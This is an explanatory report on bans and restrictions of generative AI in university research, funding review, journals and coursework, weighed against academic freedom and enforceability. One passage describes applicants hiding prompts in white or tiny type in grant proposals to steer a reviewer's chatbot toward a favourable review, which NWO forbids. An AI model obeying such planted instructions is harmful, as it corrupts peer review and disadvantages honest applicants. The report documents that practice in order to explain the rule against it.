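# Bans and restrictions on AI use in university research, and the objections from academic freedom and enforceability

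## What counts as a ban on AI, and what does academic freedom protect?

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that produces text, code, images or analysis on request. These tools write using a large language model (LLM), which developers train to predict the next piece of text. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, universities, research funders, journals and conferences have written rules about how scholars may use such software, ranging from outright bans to permission. Opponents of the strict rules object that they infringe academic freedom and that nobody can tell whether researchers obey them. The strength of each objection depends on what a given rule forbids and what academic freedom covers, and people use both "ban" and "academic freedom" loosely.

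People use the term "AI ban" for rules that differ widely in scope. An epidemiologist at a public university who studies hospital infections might want to use a chatbot to search the literature, write code to clean her data, analyse patient records, draft a paper, and review a colleague's manuscript for a journal. If the journal bans AI in peer review, she loses only the last use. If her partner hospital forbids sending patient records to outside companies, she can't use AI for the analysis unless she runs a model on the hospital's own computers. If her department bans "AI in research" without further detail, she loses all five uses, apparently including the literature search, though the department may not have considered that ordinary search engines now have AI built in.

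### Types of rule

Most rules on AI in research are one of four types or a mix of them. The right-hand column shows how each type applies to the epidemiologist's data-cleaning code.

| Type of rule | Definition | Her data-cleaning code |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Forbids AI for a whole activity, whether or not the user discloses it | She writes it without AI |
| Ban by default | Forbids AI unless a named person or a stated condition allows it | She needs a yes first |
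| Disclosure rule | Allows AI but requires the user to say how she used it | She uses a chatbot and reports it in the paper |
| Approved-tool rule | Allows only AI products that the institution has licensed or vetted | She uses the university's chatbot, not her private account |

Many institutions have no rule for a given task, so whether it is allowed depends on their default. Poudyal (2026), in *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, wrote 15 short cases of student AI use and worked out how the published rules of 20 Australian universities would classify each. Neither Curtin University nor RMIT University mentioned generative AI in its binding rules. Curtin's guidance prohibited AI use by default unless students had written permission, and only one of the 15 cases lacked a defensible answer. RMIT referred students to their course requirements but had no fallback for courses without any, and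 ten cases lacked a defensible answer. These rules are for students, but a research policy with the same gap would leave the epidemiologist equally unsure what is allowed.

Disclosing AI use does not make it permitted either. Where AI is banned by default, someone who declares using it has reported a breach. Poudyal compared a student who declared a largely AI-written first draft with one who did not mention it, and the two cases received the same classification at 16 of the 20 universities.

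Deciding whether a rule is a ban can be hard. Poudyal set aside 75 labels for checking, and a second coder who could not see them agreed on only 43. Half of the 32 disagreements were about whether a rule clearly prohibited the conduct or only might prohibit it.

### Why a scale from "allowed" to "banned" misleads

Surveys of policy often sort institutions roughly by how far they permit AI, which does not always show whether a particular use is banned. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, sorted 55 policy documents, mostly on student assessment, by their default stance. Four prohibit AI, 24 permit it with limits and 14 leave the decision to individual staff. Ansari was the only human coder, had an LLM propose the codes, and drew heavily on British documents, so the counts describe only that sample. Where staff decide, a student can meet an outright ban in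 one course and free use in the next. A policy that permits AI with limits may still forbid exactly what a particular person wants to do.

Rules differ most obviously by task. In Poudyal's cases, 16 of the 20 universities had no defensible answer for a student who used AI to find sources and then checked them. Only two had no answer for a student who let AI rewrite sentences and declared it, though the other 18 split between conditional permission, a possible breach and clear prohibition. The universities had written their rules mainly for finished text. If research policies follow the same pattern, the epidemiologist will find more guidance on her draft than on her literature search.

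Journals make finer distinctions. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a recorded panel of editors, Hswen described the medical journal JAMA's approach: authors disclose the use, the prompt and the model, and face extra restrictions in letters and opinion pieces. The publisher Wiley requires disclosure when AI substantially edits, develops or translates part of a manuscript, but exempts basic help with spelling and grammar. Neither policy can be classed simply as allowing or banning AI. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) counts 27 journals that strictly prohibit AI and 3,556 that require disclosure. The prohibition category covers only use by authors, so a journal outside the 27 may still forbid its reviewers to use AI.

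Whether a use is allowed also depends on the tool, the data and the person. The epidemiologist might be free to paste public weather records into any chatbot, but commit a serious breach by pasting in patient records. A request that is fine in a product the university has licensed may be forbidden in a free account. She can share her own unpublished results with a chatbot, but she has to keep the results in a manuscript she is reviewing confidential. A doctoral student in her group may face thesis rules that she does not.

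Restrictions also differ in who can grant permission. Poudyal recorded an express requirement for prior permission in 128 of the 300 combinations of university and case, and some discretion for the teacher in 204. In research, permission might come from a supervisor, an ethics committee, a data-protection officer or an editor. A strict default with same-day approval probably constrains a researcher less than a lenient-sounding policy under which nobody can approve anything.

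### Who makes the rules

Six kinds of rule-maker can restrict a researcher's use of AI:

- the state, through statutes, government orders and data-protection law;
- the university, through its regulations, employment terms and choice of software licences;
- a faculty or department, which often sets the rules for theses and shared data;
- the head of a laboratory, who decides how the group works and may never write the rule down;
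- a funder, which attaches conditions to applications, to grants and to the review of other people's applications;
- a journal or conference, which sets terms for authors and reviewers.

The epidemiologist can answer to all six at once, and permission from one does not bind the others, so for each task she has to satisfy the strictest. Rule-makers within the same group also disagree. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites an analysis of computer-science conferences, which found that rules for authors multiplied between 2023 and 2025 and varied in their leniency and sanctions.

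Journals, employers and governments also have different powers over a researcher, which matters for the argument about academic freedom. A journal can reject her paper but cannot dismiss her, and she can submit the paper elsewhere. It is much harder for her to change employers or move to another country.

It also matters whether a university's academics or its managers wrote the rule. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) surveyed its members in December 2024 for *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025). Seventy-one per cent of respondents said that administrations overwhelmingly led decisions and initiatives on AI. About 500 of the 5,000 members invited replied, so people with a grievance may well be over-represented. Respondents complained mostly about managers bringing AI in rather than keeping it out.

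### What the founding texts protect

Scholars usually understand academic freedom as the freedom to choose one's subject, pursue it, publish on it and teach it within the standards of one's profession. Three texts are the usual authorities, and their legal force differs greatly.

The best-known statement of academic freedom in the United States is the AAUP's *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, a professional standard, not a statute, which the association agreed with a body representing colleges. It entitles teachers, including researchers who do not teach, to "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results", provided they perform their other academic duties adequately. Paid research requires an understanding with the institution. The Statement contains nothing about research methods or tools. It brings in professional standards indirectly, by attaching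 duties to academic freedom and by saying that when a university charges someone with incompetence, the hearing should include testimony from other scholars.

Its forerunner, the AAUP's *1915 Declaration of Principles on Academic Freedom and Academic Tenure*, is much more explicit about method. The declaration makes a scholar's liberty to present conclusions depend on their being "conclusions gained by a scholar's method and held in a scholar's spirit". Others may therefore judge a scholar's method, but the drafting committee held that only members of the academic profession may do so, and it expressly excluded lay governing boards. Either a defender or an opponent of a ban could quote this passage, depending on who imposed the ban. The passage gives either side only limited support, because the committee thought freedom of research so secure that it set the subject aside, and it developed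 its view of method with disputes over teaching and public speech in mind.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation concerning the Status of Higher-Education Teaching Personnel in 1997. The Recommendation sets an international standard for member states but does not bind them as a treaty would. It includes in academic freedom the freedom to carry out research and publish the results, without constriction by prescribed doctrine. It ties research to professional standards more directly than the 1940 Statement does, because it makes the right to do research without interference subject to recognised principles of intellectual rigour, scientific inquiry and research ethics. Its passage on research does not list methods or instruments. The wording may soon change, since UNESCO (2026) has begun revising it and plans to put a new text before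 its General Conference in November 2027.

Article 5(3) of the German constitution is the shortest of the three and the only one that is binding law. Its first sentence is "Arts and sciences, research and teaching shall be free" in the English version published by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*. The second sentence adds that freedom of teaching does not release anyone from allegiance to the constitution. The article does not mention methods or professional standards, so German courts have had to work out what the freedom covers.

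None of the three explicitly protects or excludes a researcher's choice of tools. Those who claim that academic freedom includes a right to use AI therefore have to derive it from the broader freedom to do research, while those who disagree have to appeal to professional standards or a competing right. Academic freedom can also be a reason to restrict AI. The AAUP's committee on AI recommended that universities prohibit any technology that threatens the academic freedom of their faculty.

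### The scholar's freedom and the university's

Institutional autonomy is a university's freedom to govern its own academic affairs. The Academic Freedom Index (2026) quotes the 1997 Recommendation, which defines it as the "degree of self-governance necessary for effective decision making" about academic work, standards and management, consistent with public accountability and respect for academic freedom. The index, which rates countries on the judgements of 2,357 scholars, scores autonomy separately from the individual's freedom to research and teach.

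University autonomy and individual academic freedom usually support each other. According to the index, individual scholars are freer in countries whose universities have more autonomy. Some scholars and politicians object that autonomous universities may suppress unwelcome viewpoints. A correlation between countries cannot settle what should happen when the two freedoms conflict inside one university, as they can over an AI ban. The university that forbids the epidemiologist's chatbot is exercising its autonomy, while she objects on the grounds of her academic freedom. The 1997 Recommendation partly supports her objection, since it warns universities not to use autonomy as a pretext for limiting academics' rights, but it does not settle whether those rights include using a chatbot.

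The index also defines "non-academic actors" broadly, to include politicians, businesses, private funders, and even university managers if someone outside the university appointed them. By that standard, a ban is self-government if the faculty senate votes for it but could be interference if an externally appointed president imposes it.

### The two objections

The objection from academic freedom is that scholars and their peers are the people competent to decide how to investigate a subject, so an authority that forbids a research tool makes a decision that belongs to them. Dotan, Parker and Radzilowicz (2024) argue more broadly, in *Responsible Adoption of Generative AI in Higher Education*, that the top-down AI rules common in private companies conflict with academic freedom and with the faculty's role in governing universities.

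The other objection concerns enforceability, meaning whether an institution can find breaches, prove them to a fair standard and punish them without undue burden. Ansari holds that nobody can now tell with confidence whether a human produced a given piece of student work. If the same is true of research, a ban mainly restricts the people who are willing to obey it.

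## What do universities, funders and journals forbid researchers to do with AI?

Rules on AI rarely require researchers to give it up altogether. None of the seven universities compared below bans all AI in research, most major publishers let authors use it if they disclose it, and funders usually let applicants use it for at least part of a proposal. The strictest prohibitions apply to people who judge other researchers' work. Some individual laboratories ban AI entirely.

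### Laboratories that ban AI completely

*Universities are failing this AI moment* (Blekhman, 2026) describes a panel for new biological sciences faculty at the University of Chicago. Some laboratories there use AI for "essentially everything they do", including writing code, running analyses and drafting papers. Others prohibit any use of AI in the lab, and most fall somewhere in between. Blekhman, who works at the university, doesn't name the laboratories, count them or reproduce their rules. The account is good evidence that such bans exist, but it gives little indication of how common they are and doesn't describe their exceptions or penalties.

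The University of Chicago also gives all its faculty, staff and students free access to Claude Enterprise, the business version of Anthropic's chatbot. A doctoral student there can therefore have a university licence but a supervisor who forbids her to use it. Blekhman thinks laboratories on both sides have strong arguments, but that universities can't leave the decision entirely to them because the risks of misuse extend beyond the lab. A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reached a similar conclusion in August 2026 and called for coordinated institutional guidelines.

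### What American universities tell researchers

Prohibition looks much rarer at universities. For *Generative artificial intelligence for academic research*, Ganguly, Johri and colleagues (2025) searched Google in July and August 2024 for guidance from the 146 American universities in the top research tier of the Carnegie Classification, a standard grouping of US institutions. They found 30 with public guidance on research that met their criteria. Of these, 28 left the decision to the researcher and listed benefits and risks, while the other two disallowed AI in the research process.

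Even those two may not be total bans. Ganguly and colleagues give only one example, an advisory highlighting what federal agencies and publishers prohibit, which sounds more like a summary of other people's rules than a ban by the university. The figure of 28 combines policies, guidelines and "best practices", so it doesn't show how many universities had binding rules. The search also excluded anything behind a login and found no qualifying guidance at the remaining 116 universities. All of this is now more than two years old, and some universities have probably revised their guidance since.

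Twenty-four of the 30 universities referred researchers to at least one outside policy, from a federal agency, a publisher or another body, and 23 explained how to disclose AI use. Seventeen warned against entering unpublished research into an AI tool. Twenty stated who would be accountable for AI use, but only nine stressed that lead researchers should discuss responsible use with their staff. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that universities have put the burden of compliance on the individual researcher. If a university mainly refers its staff to funders and journals, the prohibitions that matter to staff are those set by funders and journals.

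### Radboud's two sets of rules

Radboud University in the Netherlands has some of the strictest written guidance, though it covers only a small part of the university. Mark Dingemanse wrote *Generative AI and research integrity* in April 2024 for two institutes in the Faculty of Arts, one for language studies and one for history and culture. Its first principle on generative AI is that scholars should "not use it unless" they can do so with honesty, scrupulousness, transparency, independence and responsibility. These virtues come from the Dutch code for research integrity, which binds all research at Radboud. The principle amounts to a ban by default, but, unusually, researchers decide for themselves whether they have met the condition.

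Dingemanse argues that most current generative AI undermines the five virtues by design. The tools erase authorship, reproduce biases and hide which version produced a result, and scholars who let them do the writing also give up the thinking involved. The guidance still accepts some "limited and well-circumscribed" uses. Scholars may look up synonyms, generate variations on text they have already written, or brainstorm project names. In the research itself, they may correct scanning errors in historical sources, create synthetic data to test an analysis, or add summaries to a dataset. Dingemanse suggests that a thesaurus, a colleague or an established analysis method would often do these jobs better.

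Researchers who use AI must disclose it and, for research output, record the prompts, model versions and dates. They must never pass off AI output as human work, except possibly in studies of generative AI itself, where telling participants might spoil the experiment. Even then, they must tell the ethics reviewers and report the AI use with the results.

Radboud University's campus-wide rules are less hostile to AI. *Responsible engagement with generative AI* presents AI as an opportunity with risks and sets nine interim rules for staff and students while the university prepares a full policy and separate research guidelines. The most restrictive are "Only use GenAI when it is really necessary" and a requirement to use only authorised applications, which for text currently means Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Users may not enter personal or confidential data or let AI make decisions, and should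 preferably avoid using it for images and audio.

The two documents conflict over which tools to use. Dingemanse advises researchers to choose open, non-proprietary models that run locally, because other people can inspect them and reproduce the results. Copilot Chat is a proprietary cloud service, so using it goes against that advice. But a historian who followed her Arts faculty's guidance and installed an open model on her laptop would apparently break the campus rule.

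### Approved tools at Copenhagen and Leiden

On 8 May 2024, the University of Copenhagen told employees not to enter personal data or confidential or copyrighted information into AI tools, and to use only Copilot Enterprise, which it had licensed (*Three guidelines and a new tool for using AI*, 2024). That ruled out ChatGPT for any university work. Karen Rahbek, the director of IT, explained that Copilot deletes a chat and its link to the user afterwards, whereas most AI tools store what people type and use it to develop the model.

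The limits on data also applied inside Copilot. Read literally, the limit on copyrighted material would have stopped researchers from pasting in most journal articles for a summary. The university described the guidelines as a first step, and its research council planned to discuss AI in research separately.

Leiden University classifies software as green (permitted), orange (for exceptional cases) or red (forbidden). Its *Working with AI* explains that no AI tool is green yet because none meets all the university's security and privacy requirements. In the meantime, staff may use Copilot but not ChatGPT.

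They may also share only documents labelled "Public" with any AI tool. This probably constrains researchers more than the choice of software does, since little research in progress is public. The epidemiologist from the previous section could ask Copilot about a published paper, but could not give it her own draft or unpublished results unless she was willing to label them public.

Leiden's law school is more relaxed about AI in research. Leiden University's *Guidelines for using genAI in research* (2026) introduced the school's own guidelines in March 2026, remarking that generative AI in research "is here to stay". The school's guidelines offer tips for each stage of a project, starting with the research idea or the grant application. Legal scholars at Leiden therefore have their faculty's encouragement to use AI, but the university permits only a very short list of software.

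Two other universities restrict particular uses of AI. Maastricht University's *AI guidance* tells staff that improving their own text with AI could be acceptable but that relying on it to create text from scratch is not. The University of Liverpool's *University guidance on GenAI for research* classes several uses as unacceptable, among them submitting AI-generated text as original research, uploading unpublished data to public tools, and relying solely on AI for a systematic literature review without human validation. Liverpool does support using AI to draft and reword grant bids. Neither university explains how much rewriting makes AI text the researcher's own, so researchers could read either rule as strict or fairly mild.

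### Permission with conditions at Oxford and Arizona

The University of Oxford forbids very little. Its *Policy for using Generative AI in Research* (version 1.0), adopted in September 2025, aims to "enable and support" safe and productive use of the technology. Researchers' main duty is to declare "substantive use", which includes analysing data, reviewing literature, developing hypotheses, generating code, and transcribing interviews to save time. Using AI to format a document, improve one's English or help a non-native speaker translate does not count as substantive.

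Researchers need to declare only separate AI tools, not AI functions inside software they already use. This deals with the problem of search engines with built-in AI, which a bare ban on "AI in research" leaves unsolved. The rule may work less well as companies build more capable AI into word processors and statistics packages, because researchers could then do substantial work with AI without having to declare it.

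Under Oxford's policy, researchers may upload confidential material to generative AI tools only if they can guarantee it will stay confidential, and they need ethics approval to upload personal data as part of research. The policy covers staff, students and visitors who use the university's premises, facilities or funding, but it does not apply to research on generative AI itself.

Oxford offers all its staff and students ChatGPT Edu free of charge under an agreement with OpenAI. Leiden forbids ChatGPT on the grounds that whatever people type into it becomes training data, a problem Oxford avoids by contract. Much of the difference between a restrictive university and a permissive one can therefore result from which licence each has bought.

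The University of Arizona goes a step further and "encourages" AI in research. The University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research* recommends a scheme by the research ethicists Resnik and Hosseini, which sorts uses by whether the researcher has to disclose them:

- She must disclose using AI to form hypotheses, draft or translate text, or analyse data.
- She may choose whether to disclose using it to correct grammar, find references or brainstorm a title.
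- She need not disclose using it to suggest a clearer word or to organise a project's files.

Arizona also tells researchers to keep all their chat logs, as they would raw data, in case anyone questions the work. That could be more burdensome than any of Radboud's nine rules, at least for someone who uses a chatbot many times a day.

### Which university rules bind?

The titles of these documents don't reliably indicate how binding they are. Copenhagen's "guidelines" consist of outright prohibitions, and Arizona's include a list headed "Requirements".

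| Rules | Date | Form | Stated consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radboud University, two Arts institutes | April 2024 | Guidelines resting on a binding national code | Passing off AI text as human-written counts as misconduct |
| Radboud University, whole campus | Undated, interim | Nine rules | None in the university's summary |
| University of Copenhagen | May 2024 | Guidelines worded as prohibitions | None stated |
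| Leiden University | Undated | Five "golden rules" | Sharing non-public information counts as a data breach |
| University of Oxford | September 2025 | Policy that researchers have to meet | Review under the university's research-integrity procedure |
| University of Arizona | Undated; cites August 2026 guidance | Best practice plus requirements | Professional-conduct and academic-integrity codes apply |

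Of the European universities in the table, Oxford has the most permissive formal policy and the clearest route from a breach to an investigation. The stricter universities mostly leave it unclear what would happen to a researcher who secretly used ChatGPT. She might be disciplined under her employment terms, but the AI rules themselves don't provide for discipline.

In the United States, at least, advice that isn't binding can still affect the outcome of a misconduct case. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the US Public Health Service, including biomedical research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In guidance released on 14 August 2026, ORI does not require universities to have rules on generative AI, but it says such rules may help a committee decide a case. University of Arizona staff explain that a finding of misconduct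 requires a significant departure from the accepted practices of the research community, committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. A committee could use a university's or funder's published advice as evidence of what those practices are.

### Why funders are strictest with reviewers

The Dutch Research Council (NWO), the main public research funder in the Netherlands, bans juries, referees and committee members from using generative AI. It introduced the ban provisionally in January 2024 (Folia, *Dutch Research Council bans use of AI by reviewers*, 2024) and made it permanent a year later (Erasmus Magazine, *No ChatGPT if you work for NWO*, 2025).

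Delta's *No ChatGPT if you work for NWO*, which covers the same guideline, reports that applicants may use AI as long as they know the risks, such as invented footnotes and plagiarism, and that NWO advises them to be transparent. NWO's own staff may use only approved tools, which at first included only the translation program DeepL.

NWO tightened its ban on reviewers using AI in 2026. Erasmus Magazine's *NWO bans secret AI prompts in grant applications* reports that reviewers must now formally confirm in NWO's system that they have not used AI. NWO also forbade applicants to plant hidden prompts in a proposal, meaning instructions in white or tiny type that steer a chatbot towards a favourable review. Such prompts would have no effect if every reviewer obeyed the ban, but a spokesperson conceded that an outside reviewer might still use AI. NWO considers AI detectors unreliable and does not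 use them, so the ban relies largely on the reviewer's word. The "permanent" ban may also change, since NWO says it could look into AI for reviewing in future.

NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023), a notice issued on 23 June, barred reviewers from using generative AI for "analyzing and formulating peer review critiques" of grant applications and contract proposals. Reviewers and members of the NIH's advisory councils must sign an agreement that includes the prohibition. The NIH may make an exception for technology that a reviewer needs for accessibility, if the reviewer tells the responsible official beforehand. The notice refers reviewers to the NIH's existing rules on confidentiality in peer review for the consequences of a breach. NIH (2026) restated the prohibition as current in May.

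Funders restrict reviewers more than applicants mainly to protect confidentiality. A proposal contains unpublished ideas and preliminary results, which the applicant shares on the understanding that only the people judging it will see them. A reviewer who pastes the text into an online chatbot gives it to a technology company without her consent. The NIH objects in its notice that AI tools offer "no guarantee of where data are being sent, saved, viewed, or used". The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of research outside medicine, similarly warned in its *Notice to Research Community* (2023) that it cannot stop an outside AI system from recording and sharing what a reviewer discloses. An applicant who uploads her own proposal risks exposing only her own unpublished work, unless she has collaborators who would object.

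However, confidentiality justifies only part of a ban like the NIH's. A reviewer could run a model on her own computer without sharing the proposal with anyone, so a funder needs another reason to forbid that.

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds researchers across the European Union, restricts how reviewers of grant proposals may use AI. Its guidelines, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (March 2026), require reviewers to keep proposals confidential and to do the understanding and judging themselves, a principle the ERC calls non-delegation. Reviewers therefore may not have AI summarize a proposal, even if the model runs on their own computer and the proposal stays confidential. They also may not ask AI for a first draft of a review, even if they mean to rewrite it, or ask whether their review has missed anything important.

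The two principles also leave some room for AI. The ERC lets reviewers use it to search for background on a proposal's topic, and to polish or translate their reports if they reveal nothing from the proposal and no personal data. They may also use a secure local tool to expand their own bullet points into paragraphs if it adds no new judgements, although the ERC prefers the bullet points. The epidemiologist could therefore use AI on the prose of an ERC review, but the NIH's ban on using AI to formulate critiques appears to forbid this in its reviews.

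Other European funders also restrict AI use in peer review without banning it completely. In its *New guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence in peer reviews*, the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) asks reviewers to form their own opinion first, then lets them use AI to polish the text or help search the literature. The German Research Foundation (DFG) permits reviewers to use AI only under principles that protect applicants' interests and the confidentiality of the review.

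The third version of the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (May 2026) asks researchers not to use generative AI "substantially" in peer review or in evaluating proposals. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission offers them as a model for universities and funders, and for applicants to the EU's own research programme. The April 2025 version gave one example of substantial use, delegating the assessment of a paper. The new version adds drafting the review report and getting help to understand a paper's main elements, though reviewers may still use AI to clarify the odd concept. It therefore discourages asking a chatbot to explain a difficult manuscript, which the earlier version did not clearly do.

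### What applicants may not do

The NIH is unusual in also restricting applicants. In July 2025 it issued a policy that, for applications from 25 September, it would not consider any that are "substantially developed by AI, or contain sections substantially developed by AI" (NIH, 2025). It reasons that these do not contain the applicant's original ideas. The policy also limits each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, to six applications a year. The NIH had evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round.

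The NIH's penalties are heavier than any the universities threaten in their AI rules. If the NIH detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity as possible misconduct and, in the meantime, disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or terminate the grant. The NIH also says it will keep using the latest detection technology, although the Dutch funder NWO rejects such software as unreliable.

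Applicants have less guidance on what "substantially" means. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) allows them to use AI in "limited aspects to reduce administrative burden". The reminder of May 2026 adds that researchers may edit or polish text with AI where their institutions, journals and funders allow it, and that the NIH does not plan to object to responsible use. An applicant can plainly use AI to fix her grammar, but not to write the whole proposal. If she dictates her ideas and AI turns them into three pages on methods, she could argue that the ideas are hers, but the rule refers to how she developed the section, so the NIH could still refuse to consider the application.

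The line between a broken rule and misconduct is also unsettled. The May reminder, which NIH staff wrote with ORI, lists presenting invented references as real as possible data fabrication. ORI's August guidance is more cautious. According to the University of Arizona's summary, an invented reference may not meet the legal definition of fabricated data unless the references are themselves the data, as in a literature review. The researcher may still have broken a funder's or journal's policy. ORI regards disclosing AI use as helpful to a researcher's defence, but a disclosed use can still be evidence of misconduct if it departs from the accepted practices of her field.

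Other funders usually ask applicants to disclose their AI use. The NSF expects applicants to explain it in the project description, and Arizona warns its staff that the agency may flag a proposal for misconduct if they don't. The EU guidelines advise funders to ask applicants to declare substantial use and to make sure that those who do are not disadvantaged. The Australian Research Council's revised policy lets applicants use generative AI to support some tasks, according to Digital Watch's *Generative AI policy updated by Australian Research Council*.

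### How *Science* dropped its ban

Outright bans on AI-written text were more prominent among journals in early 2023 than they are now. The best known came from the *Science* family of journals, published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. On 26 January 2023, editor-in-chief Holden Thorp announced that text from ChatGPT or any other AI tool "cannot be used in the work" (Becker's Hospital Review, *ChatGPT can't be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say*). The ban also covered figures, images and graphics. Thorp treated a breach as scientific misconduct, but exempted datasets that researchers deliberately generate with AI for a study.

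Thorp presented the ban as a clarification of an existing rule. Authors had always certified that their work was original, and Thorp argued that text from ChatGPT is not original because it is plagiarised from ChatGPT. This argument depends on treating a program as someone a person can plagiarise, though Thorp also held that a program cannot be an author. An editor can defend the ban more simply by arguing that authors should write the papers they sign.

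The ban lasted less than ten months. On 16 November 2023 the journals dropped what their publisher called its "very restrictive stance", according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023). Authors could use AI in their research and in writing the manuscript if they disclosed it in the cover letter and the acknowledgements. They also had to give the tool, its version and the full prompt, which could mean reporting dozens of prompts for one manuscript.

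In under four years, *Science* has gone from treating text written by ChatGPT as misconduct to what seems to be a policy of accepting it if authors disclose it. Manusights, a commercial vendor that checked the *Science* journals' policy in October 2026, reports that authors must declare AI drafting and translation in the acknowledgements, with the model's name and version, and describe any use in the research itself in the methods section. They do not have to declare AI copy editing, but they still need editors' permission to use AI-generated images.

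Most large publishers now let authors use AI if they disclose it, according to guidance from the MIT Communication Lab (2023, updated November 2026). The guidance lists *Science*, Elsevier, Springer Nature and the JAMA Network among them. Only a small minority of journals still forbid authors to use AI altogether.

The journals relaxed their rule for authors in November 2023 but continued to bar reviewers from using AI because, in the publisher's words, it "could breach the confidentiality of the manuscript".

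## What do the rules for courses, exams and theses say?

Universities restrict AI more heavily in coursework than in research because the two have different purposes. A journal publishes the epidemiologist's paper for its result, which still stands if a chatbot wrote correct code to clean her data. When she sets the same task in her statistics course, she already knows the answer and wants to find out whether her students can program, which she can't learn from code a chatbot wrote. A doctoral thesis serves both purposes, since it adds a result to the field and qualifies its author as a researcher.

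On this reasoning, teachers should relax the rules as students advance, and some computing instructors do. In *Editrail* (2026), a study of how instructors track students' AI use in programming, eight instructors banned AI entirely in introductory courses and twelve allowed it with conditions. None reported a ban in advanced courses, where students could use AI if they disclosed it.

### Edinburgh's ban in philosophy

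The philosophy department at the University of Edinburgh adopted one of the stricter rules in 2026. *Does Your Department Have an AI Policy?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reproduces the text, which opens with the slogan "Edinburgh philosophy is human made!"

The department's broad definition of AI covers automated paraphrasing tools, image, audio and video generators, any system that answers questions in ordinary language, and anything else that uses an LLM. It names ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Midjourney, Copilot and Grammarly, along with every tool on ELM, the university's own AI platform. Students therefore can't use the university's own AI tools for work the department marks. The definition excludes standard spell-checkers, citation managers, and grammar checkers that comply with the university's proofreading policy.

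The ban applies to "writing, revising, and editing" any work that students submit for assessment, including essays, take-home exams, and undergraduate and postgraduate dissertations. The department may refer breaches to the school's misconduct office. A one-line summary at the top of the policy is broader and prohibits AI "when completing assessed work". If a student asks Claude to explain a passage of Kant and then writes her essay alone, the summary seems to forbid this, because she has arguably used AI to complete the essay. The full statement seems to allow it, because she hasn't used AI to write, revise or edit the essay.

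Despite the slogan, the policy is a ban only by default. The lecturer who runs a course can replace it with another policy, and adjustments that the university has approved for a student's disability take precedence over it. The policy also binds only students, so a lecturer who enforces it against her dissertation students could still have ChatGPT redraft her own journal article.

A member of the department gave Daily Nous nine reasons for the ban, and several are hard to reconcile with that exemption for staff. Some are about learning, since a student who has a machine write for her misses the practice. But the department also objects to AI's shallow prose, its biases, its use of authors' texts without consent, its energy consumption and the power of the companies that sell it, and these objections apply equally to a professor's use. The main educational reason may too, because the department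 holds that the study *and practice* of philosophy consist of articulating one's thoughts. If so, writing a philosophy paper is part of the research and not just a way to report a result, and the usual argument for treating research more leniently is weaker in philosophy than in epidemiology. The department could reply that its staff have already learned to think for themselves and can judge what to delegate.

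The post drew 184 comments, many of them hostile to the policy. One common objection was that the department is leaving graduates unprepared to work in a world full of AI. Other commenters answered that students will get plenty of practice with chatbots elsewhere, since a philosophy department is a small part of their education and an even smaller part of their lives. Aeon Skoble compared AI to a forklift, which is great for stocking a warehouse but useless for getting strong. The argument that students will practice elsewhere works well for one department, but it would be weaker if every department adopted the same rule, because students would then have to learn to use AI in their field without any teaching.

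Derek Baker objected that the department's reasons for banning AI, namely that students should think for themselves, that AI exploits other people's texts and that it enriches large companies, apply equally to ordinary grammar checkers, some of which the policy allows. Patrick Lin replied that products such as Grammarly now do far more than check grammar, and that a small exception would invite abuse. A researcher whom Kapoor interviewed for the University of California similarly said that editing tools leave a student "one click away from AI rewriting the whole piece". Baker answered that if the risk of abuse is the real reason for a total ban, the department should say so. He also doubted that the ban makes cheating harder, since a student who wants to cheat can open a chatbot in seconds. Baker seems right that the published reasons don't explain where the department drew the line, but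 the line may still be sensible for the practical reason Lin gave.

### Bans in 31,692 syllabi

Edinburgh's policy is stricter than the trend in course rules at one large public university in Texas. In *How Instructors Regulate AI in College*, Chirikov (2026) used an LLM to analyse 31,692 of the university's publicly available syllabi from 2021 to 2025. According to Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026), instructors introduced highly restrictive policies after ChatGPT's release and had eased them by autumn 2025 in every discipline except the arts and humanities.

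The reasons and conditions in the syllabi also changed. The share of course materials that treated AI mainly as an academic integrity issue fell from 63 per cent in spring 2023 to 49 per cent in autumn 2025. Instructors asked students to attribute their AI use in only 1 per cent of the materials in early 2023, but in 29 per cent at the end of 2025. Only 11 per cent of the materials referred to AI as a learning tool, so most instructors who relaxed their rules were tolerating AI more than recommending it.

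Whether instructors ban AI depends heavily on the task:

| Task | Share of policies mentioning the task that ban AI for it |
|---|---|
| Drafting or revising | 79% |
| Reasoning and problem-solving | 65% |
| Coding and technical work | 20% |
| Editing or proofreading | 17% |

This is roughly what we would expect if instructors ban AI for the skills they are testing. In most courses, an essay tests reasoning and composition, and punctuation is incidental. The low figure for coding is more surprising, given how many of the *Editrail* instructors banned AI for beginners, but coding also comes up in courses that don't set out to teach it. The gap between "revising" and "editing" should also worry students, because a request to tighten a paragraph could count as either.

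Chirikov's figures come from one university and are based on what instructors wrote, which may differ from what they enforce. He told Times Higher Education that outright bans tend not to last, "possibly because they are hard to enforce". This explanation is a guess, and instructors may instead have changed their minds about AI.

Rules can also ease considerably and still be strict. Riley's *The AI Policy Patchwork* reports an analysis of 2,719 college syllabi by DormWay, the company Riley founded. Almost four in five of the syllabi that addressed AI either prohibited it or required permission first. A company's count of its own collection is weak evidence about colleges in general, and this figure combines outright bans with permission requirements. It is still compatible with Chirikov's trend, because a course that moves from banning AI to requiring permission has relaxed its rule but would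 stay in DormWay's strict category.

### The same conduct at 20 universities

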